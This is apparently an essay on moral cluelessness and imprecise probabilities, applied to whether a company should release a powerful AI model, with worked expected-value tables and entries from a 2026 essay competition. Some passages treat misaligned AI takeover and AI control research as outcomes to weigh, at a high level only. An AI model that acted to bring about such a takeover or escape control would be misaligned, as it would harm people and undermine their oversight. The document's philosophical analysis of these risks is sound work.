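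Greaves replies that unforeseeable effects cancel out when we compare expected consequences. A story in which helping leads to a murderous dictator in the 22nd century is no more plausible than one in which walking past does. Weighting these possibilities by probability therefore leaves only the foreseeable effects to consider. The reply relies on a principle of indifference, which assigns equal probabilities to possibilities when the evidence favours none of them. Lenman rejects the principle because it can give contradictory probabilities. Someone who knows only that a book's cover has a single colour could put the chance of red at one half, because it is either red or not, or at one tenth, because she can think of ten colours. Greaves answers that this shows only that the principle needs limits, and that doctors rely on something like it when they interpret medical trials.

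The unknowns don't cancel when someone has specific reasons on both sides and no clear way to weigh them. Greaves's example is a charity that gives out bednets to prevent malaria. Saving children's lives affects the size of the population, and there are reasonable arguments both that a larger population is harmful and that it is beneficial. These arguments aren't symmetric, so nothing requires us to give them equal weight. Greaves calls this complex cluelessness. A major AI release seems to involve it, because the release might speed up a race between companies or might reveal a dangerous flaw while people can still fix it.

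Greaves doesn't claim that complex cluelessness makes decisions impossible. Choosing a job or deciding whether to have children has the same structure, and most people make these choices without much distress.

### DiGiovanni's argument from unawareness

Anthony DiGiovanni took the argument further in a series of essays in 2025, *The challenge of unawareness for impartial altruist action guidance*, and restated it in June 2026. It concerns people who want to do the most good for everyone, wherever and whenever they live. They suffer from unawareness, meaning that they can't list the possible consequences of an act or can't describe them finely enough. The argument has three premises:

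- Normative: to prefer one act to another on impartial grounds, a person needs reason to expect that an idealised version of herself, able to add up all the consequences, would give it a higher expected value.
- Conceptual: if her understanding of the consequences is too coarse, she has no such reason, and the two acts are incomparable.
- Empirical: everyone's understanding of the total consequences of real acts is in fact that coarse.

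DiGiovanni concludes that nobody has an impartial reason to prefer any act to any other. But honesty and compassion can still guide people, so he doesn't conclude that nothing matters.

The normative premise rules out relying on a rule of thumb without some reason to think it leads to good results. So distinguishing a criterion of rightness from a decision procedure isn't enough to answer the argument, because we would also need a reason to think the procedure leads to good results.

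The outcome "misaligned AI takes over" illustrates the conceptual premise. This outcome covers a huge number of possible worlds, some far worse than others. To give it a single expected value, a person would have to decide how likely each kind of world is, and DiGiovanni thinks any exact choice would be arbitrary. He would instead use imprecise probabilities, which represent the person's beliefs as a set of probability distributions. One act is then better than another only if it has the higher expected value under every distribution in the set.

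In support of the empirical premise, DiGiovanni adds that people discover new possibilities in a biased way, for instance by noticing the ones they find interesting. Discovering a new danger should therefore change what they expect from possibilities they haven't yet thought of, but nobody knows by how much. This is why he denies that the unknowns cancel out here, although they do in the case of the old lady.

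He also points to causes that people came to think were harmful. In *AMA*, an online question session in July 2026, he gave the example of campaigns to reduce beef consumption. Some people who care about animals now oppose these campaigns because people may eat chicken or fish instead, which would make many more animals suffer. His questioner objected that this danger was already known, since writers had discussed it since at least 2007. DiGiovanni replied that people can be aware of a danger in outline and still give it too little weight because they don't see in detail how it would arise. This may be true, but it makes the premise harder to test, since almost any misjudgement could then count as evidence of unawareness.

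### Why work on AI risk might do harm

DiGiovanni applies the argument to AI control, research on preventing AI systems from doing harm even if they have the wrong goals. His model considers who permanently shapes the future as civilisation spreads through space. The table shows one of his examples, in which the research makes a rogue AI less likely to gain control. The values are on an arbitrary scale.

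| Who shapes the future | Change in probability | Value, case 1 | Value, case 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rogue AI | −2.0 points | 0.7 | 0.7 |
| Benevolent people | +1.0 point | 2.0 | 0.2 |
| Malevolent people | +0.1 points | −0.2 | −0.2 |
| Anything else | +0.9 points | 0 | 0 |
| Net effect of the research | | +0.0058 | −0.0122 |

The research succeeds equally well in both cases, but in case 2 it does harm because even benevolent people create little value in the future. The research could also fail in its immediate aim, for example by making companies complacent. DiGiovanni's estimates of its effect on the chance of rogue AI control range from a decrease of 2 percentage points to an increase of 1.

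He calls these numbers guesses and uses them to show that the answer depends on which guesses one makes. Greaves and MacAskill argue that uncertainty about AI work isn't this severe. They think its expected benefit is higher than 0.001 lives saved per $100 under any reasonable probability distribution.

People also disagree about what is valuable. Given the probabilities in the table, the research does good if a future shaped by benevolent people is worth at least about twice as much as one shaped by a rogue AI. Someone who gives great weight to human self-government, or who values only conscious beings and doubts that the AI is conscious, may be sure that this condition holds.

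### A release with a wide range of risk estimates

Suppose a successful release would add 1 unit of value and a catastrophe would subtract 19, so that deploying breaks even when the probability of catastrophe, p, is 5%. Suppose reasonable estimates of p range from 0.1% to 20%. The table compares deploying with holding back, which has a value of 0.

| Estimate of p | Expected value of deploying |
|---|---|
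| 0.1% | +0.98 |
| 1% | +0.80 |
| 5% | 0 |
| 20% | −3.00 |

Greaves discusses several ways to reach a verdict when estimates of the consequences disagree. A liberal rule permits both options because neither is worse on every estimate, while a restrictive rule forbids both because each is worse on some estimate. Under the version she finds most promising, it is indeterminate whether either option is permissible. The company still doesn't know what to do under any of these rules.

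The two options aren't equally good. If they were, any extra benefit from deploying would make it the better choice. But if success were worth 1.1 instead of 1, deploying would still be better at a 0.1% risk and worse at a 20% risk.

The rule can still be useful. Suppose a safeguard would halve the risk and reduce the gain from success by only 0.5%. Releasing with the safeguard is then better than releasing without it at every estimate, so the company can reject the second option without knowing p. DiGiovanni would object that this comparison leaves out the safeguard's other effects. That objection would remain even if everyone knew p, so it goes further than Narayanan and Kapoor's doubts about estimates of extinction risk.

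The rule also lets the most extreme estimate block a recommendation. If the highest estimate were 4.9%, the rule would favour deploying, but if one forecaster raised hers to 5.1%, it would no longer favour either option. So it matters a great deal which estimates count as reasonable. In the July session, DiGiovanni said that nobody has a complete standard for setting probabilities. When the choice among many distributions seems arbitrary, he includes them all. Without a complete standard, a company could easily dismiss the high estimates, and its critics could easily dismiss the low ones.

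### Acting on a best guess

Many replies appeared in the EA Forum's *Cluelessness Critiques Week*, from 17 to 23 August 2026, and its accompanying essay competition. One entrant argued that unawareness affects every decision. People eat sandwiches, for example, without being able to list all the ways a sandwich might harm them. The entrant thinks that past experience also provides some evidence about the far future, though this evidence is much weaker, and that people should act on their best guess. DiGiovanni answers that people understand how sandwiches affect them and have eaten many safely, whereas nobody has observed an act's effects on the far future.

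Another entry imagined a train that passes through a series of choices, each harder to judge than the last. The first is whether to press a button that is certain to wipe out humanity, and a later one is whether to persuade the American government to take nuclear risk more seriously. At some point along the route, preferences stop being justified and become arbitrary, but the author doesn't know where. Some real decisions could come before that point, though the author doubts that any do.

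Going with a best guess is harder when the range is as wide as in the deployment example. If the company spreads its confidence evenly over all percentages from 0.1% to 20%, the average is about 10%, so it should hold back. If it spreads its confidence evenly over orders of magnitude, the average is about 3.8%, so it should deploy. This is the red book problem again. Further evidence might give the company a reason to prefer one method, but otherwise the choice of method decides whether it deploys.

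Some philosophers, including Adam Elga, hold that rational people need sharp probabilities, partly because imprecise ones can lead people to turn down free money. Suppose one bet wins $15 if a model is safe and loses $10 if it isn't, and another bet does the reverse. Taking both guarantees a gain of $5. Someone whose probability that the model is safe ranges from 10% to 90% might refuse each bet in turn, because each has an expected loss at some probabilities in that range. DiGiovanni replies to such arguments that a person can plan ahead and choose a series of options that avoids the loss. Incomparability permits her to take both bets, but she has to plan to do so.

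A more practical reply treats the best guess as a wager. If cluelessness is true, no choice is worse than any other on impartial grounds, so a person loses nothing by following her best guess. But she may have other reasons against following that guess. For example, a company that has no idea whether a release would do more good than harm can't cite an expected benefit in response to the complaint that it never asked the public.

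### What the competition changed

Elliott Thornley won the competition, which attracted 76 entries (Aldred and Tremlett 2026, *Results*). His essay accepts imprecise probabilities but argues that they still rule out many options. Suppose a restricted release would bring 40% of the gain of a full release at half the risk. It is better than a full release if p is above about 5.8%, and better than holding back if p is below about 4.1%, so neither alternative is better on every estimate. But tossing a coin to decide between a full release and holding back has a higher expected value than the restricted release at every estimate from 0.1% to 20%. Thornley concludes that the company should reject the restricted release and, rather than toss the coin, choose an option that is uniquely best on at least one estimate.

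Both a full release and holding back pass this test, so the test doesn't settle the original choice. A restricted release that kept 60% of the gain would pass too, since it would be the best option at estimates near 5%. One judge in *Results Cluelessness Critiques Competition* objected that an option can be best on one estimate and terrible on another. The judge gave the example of someone who could keep working for a relatively responsible AI company or leave to campaign for a pause.

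Magnus Vinding, who shared second place, proposed replacing the yes-or-no rule with degrees of preference. One of his formulas takes the midpoint of each option's range of expected values, then divides the difference between the midpoints by half the combined width of the ranges. In the example, deploying ranges from −3 to +0.98 and holding back is always 0, so the result is −0.51, a moderate preference for holding back. This avoids the sudden change when one forecaster moves past 5%. But if the highest reasonable estimate were 9% instead of 20%, the result would be +0.10, a slight preference for deploying. One judge doubted that anyone could locate the ends of such a range well enough to use the formula.

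The judges withheld a further prize of up to $50,000 because no entry had significantly changed their minds. DiGiovanni was one of the three judges, so their decision isn't strong evidence that no entry refuted his argument.

### Effects that depend on coincidence

In *Causation, Cluelessness, and the Long Term*, Friederich (2025) gives a reason to ignore some unforeseeable effects but not others. Pressing a switch turns on a lamp whatever the weather and whoever is in the room, so he calls this causation insensitive. Helping the old lady leads to a particular child's existence only because countless other things happen in the right way. Friederich considers it arbitrary to single out the help as the cause, and thinks people aren't morally responsible for such effects. Complex cluelessness typically arises when several more reliable effects favor different choices.

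Researchers can often investigate those effects for projects with near-term aims. The charity evaluator GiveWell looked at whether giving out bednets makes mosquitoes resistant to insecticide, disrupts local markets or diverts skilled workers from more urgent jobs. It concluded that none of these effects was likely to outweigh the benefits.

Greaves has suggested responding to cluelessness by choosing actions mainly for their long-term effects, such as reducing the risk of extinction. Friederich replies that attempts to shape the distant future are especially likely to backfire because they rely on long chains of causes that interact in ways nobody can test in advance. For example, cutting nuclear stockpiles could make a first strike more attractive. A company that tries to stay ahead of less careful rivals might lead someone to develop AGI before anyone knows how to make it safe. This possibility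 is a problem for Anthropic's defence of working on frontier models, though it doesn't show that dropping out would be better.

Friederich's distinction helps a company somewhat, because the company can ignore how the date of a release will affect who has children with whom, and test whether the model gives usable instructions for an attack. But a release may also affect the race between companies reliably enough to matter, and the company can't learn how by testing the model before release.

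### Whether other moral theories escape

Greaves points out that any plausible moral theory gives some weight to consequences, so cluelessness is a problem for non-consequentialists too. It may even be worse for some of them. As Friederich explains, Andreas Mogensen and MacAskill make a "paralysis argument" against theories that include a duty not to cause serious harm. Suppose that launching a product will, through countless coincidences, cause 1,000 deaths over the coming centuries and prevent 1,000 others. A consequentialist can let these cancel, but someone who thinks causing a death is twice as bad as failing to prevent one has to count the launch as 1,000 deaths worse than doing nothing. Since nearly everything people do has such effects, her view implies that she should do as little as possible.

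She can avoid this conclusion if Friederich is right that people aren't responsible for effects that depend on so many coincidences. One competition entry similarly held that a duty not to harm applies only to harms that someone can describe.

A company can apply some moral rules without a forecast. For example, it can know that it has lied to a regulator or never asked for the public's consent. Applying a right against risks above a fixed level does require a forecast, but often a much easier one than predicting the next century. Suppose the level is a 1 in 10,000 chance of death. In the deployment example, the lowest estimate of catastrophe is 1 in 1,000, so if a catastrophe would kill everyone, the release would violate the right on every estimate.

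### Bracketing and the return of ends

Bracketing means basing a decision only on the consequences one isn't clueless about. The other second-place essay, written under the name Impartial Partially, defends a "bottom-up" version that considers each person separately, sets aside everyone for whom the effect is unclear, and adds up the effects on the rest. A "top-down" version looks for the largest group for which the overall effect is clear.

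These versions can conflict. Suppose a policy would benefit one of two people by 10 units and harm the other by 5, but nobody has any idea which person would benefit. It would also harm a third person by 1 unit. Under the bottom-up version, we set aside the first two people and reject the policy because it harms the third. Under the top-down version, we approve it because the total gain across all three is certain to be 4 units. One judge found the bottom-up version better motivated but doubted that it would guide many decisions. Even bednets seem good for some people in the far future and bad for others, and it is unclear whether the good outweighs the bad.

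Setting aside the far future doesn't remove the disputed risk from a powerful AI system, because a catastrophe would also kill people now alive. But it can change the threshold. If the company counts only existing people and uses Bostrom's simplest figures, the break-even probability of catastrophe is 97%, and every estimate from 0.1% to 20% favours deploying. If counting future generations lowered that threshold to 0.05%, every estimate would favour holding back. The company gets a clear answer in both cases, but the answer depends on whose lives it counts.

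A company could say it leaves out distant effects because it can't predict them, not because they don't matter. DiGiovanni objects that the company would still need a reason to divide the consequences one way rather than another. Dividing them by person, for example, could give a different result from dividing them by region of space and time.

One competition entry tries to supply such a reason by arguing for a duty not to impose foreseeable catastrophic harm on whoever lives in the future. The happy lives in a larger future can't outweigh such harm, on this view, because nobody has a claim to be brought into existence. The author thinks this duty forbids unchecked carbon emissions, since scientists understand how severe warming would hurt whoever lives through it. People working on AI safety would have to show that their own project lowers the risk.

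This is a principled reason for leaving some outcomes out, but it is itself a view about what is good and whose good counts. The author accepts that if everyone freely chose to have no more children, the painless end of humanity would wrong nobody. Someone who thinks a world with more happy people is better could agree and still see a loss large enough to change the decision.
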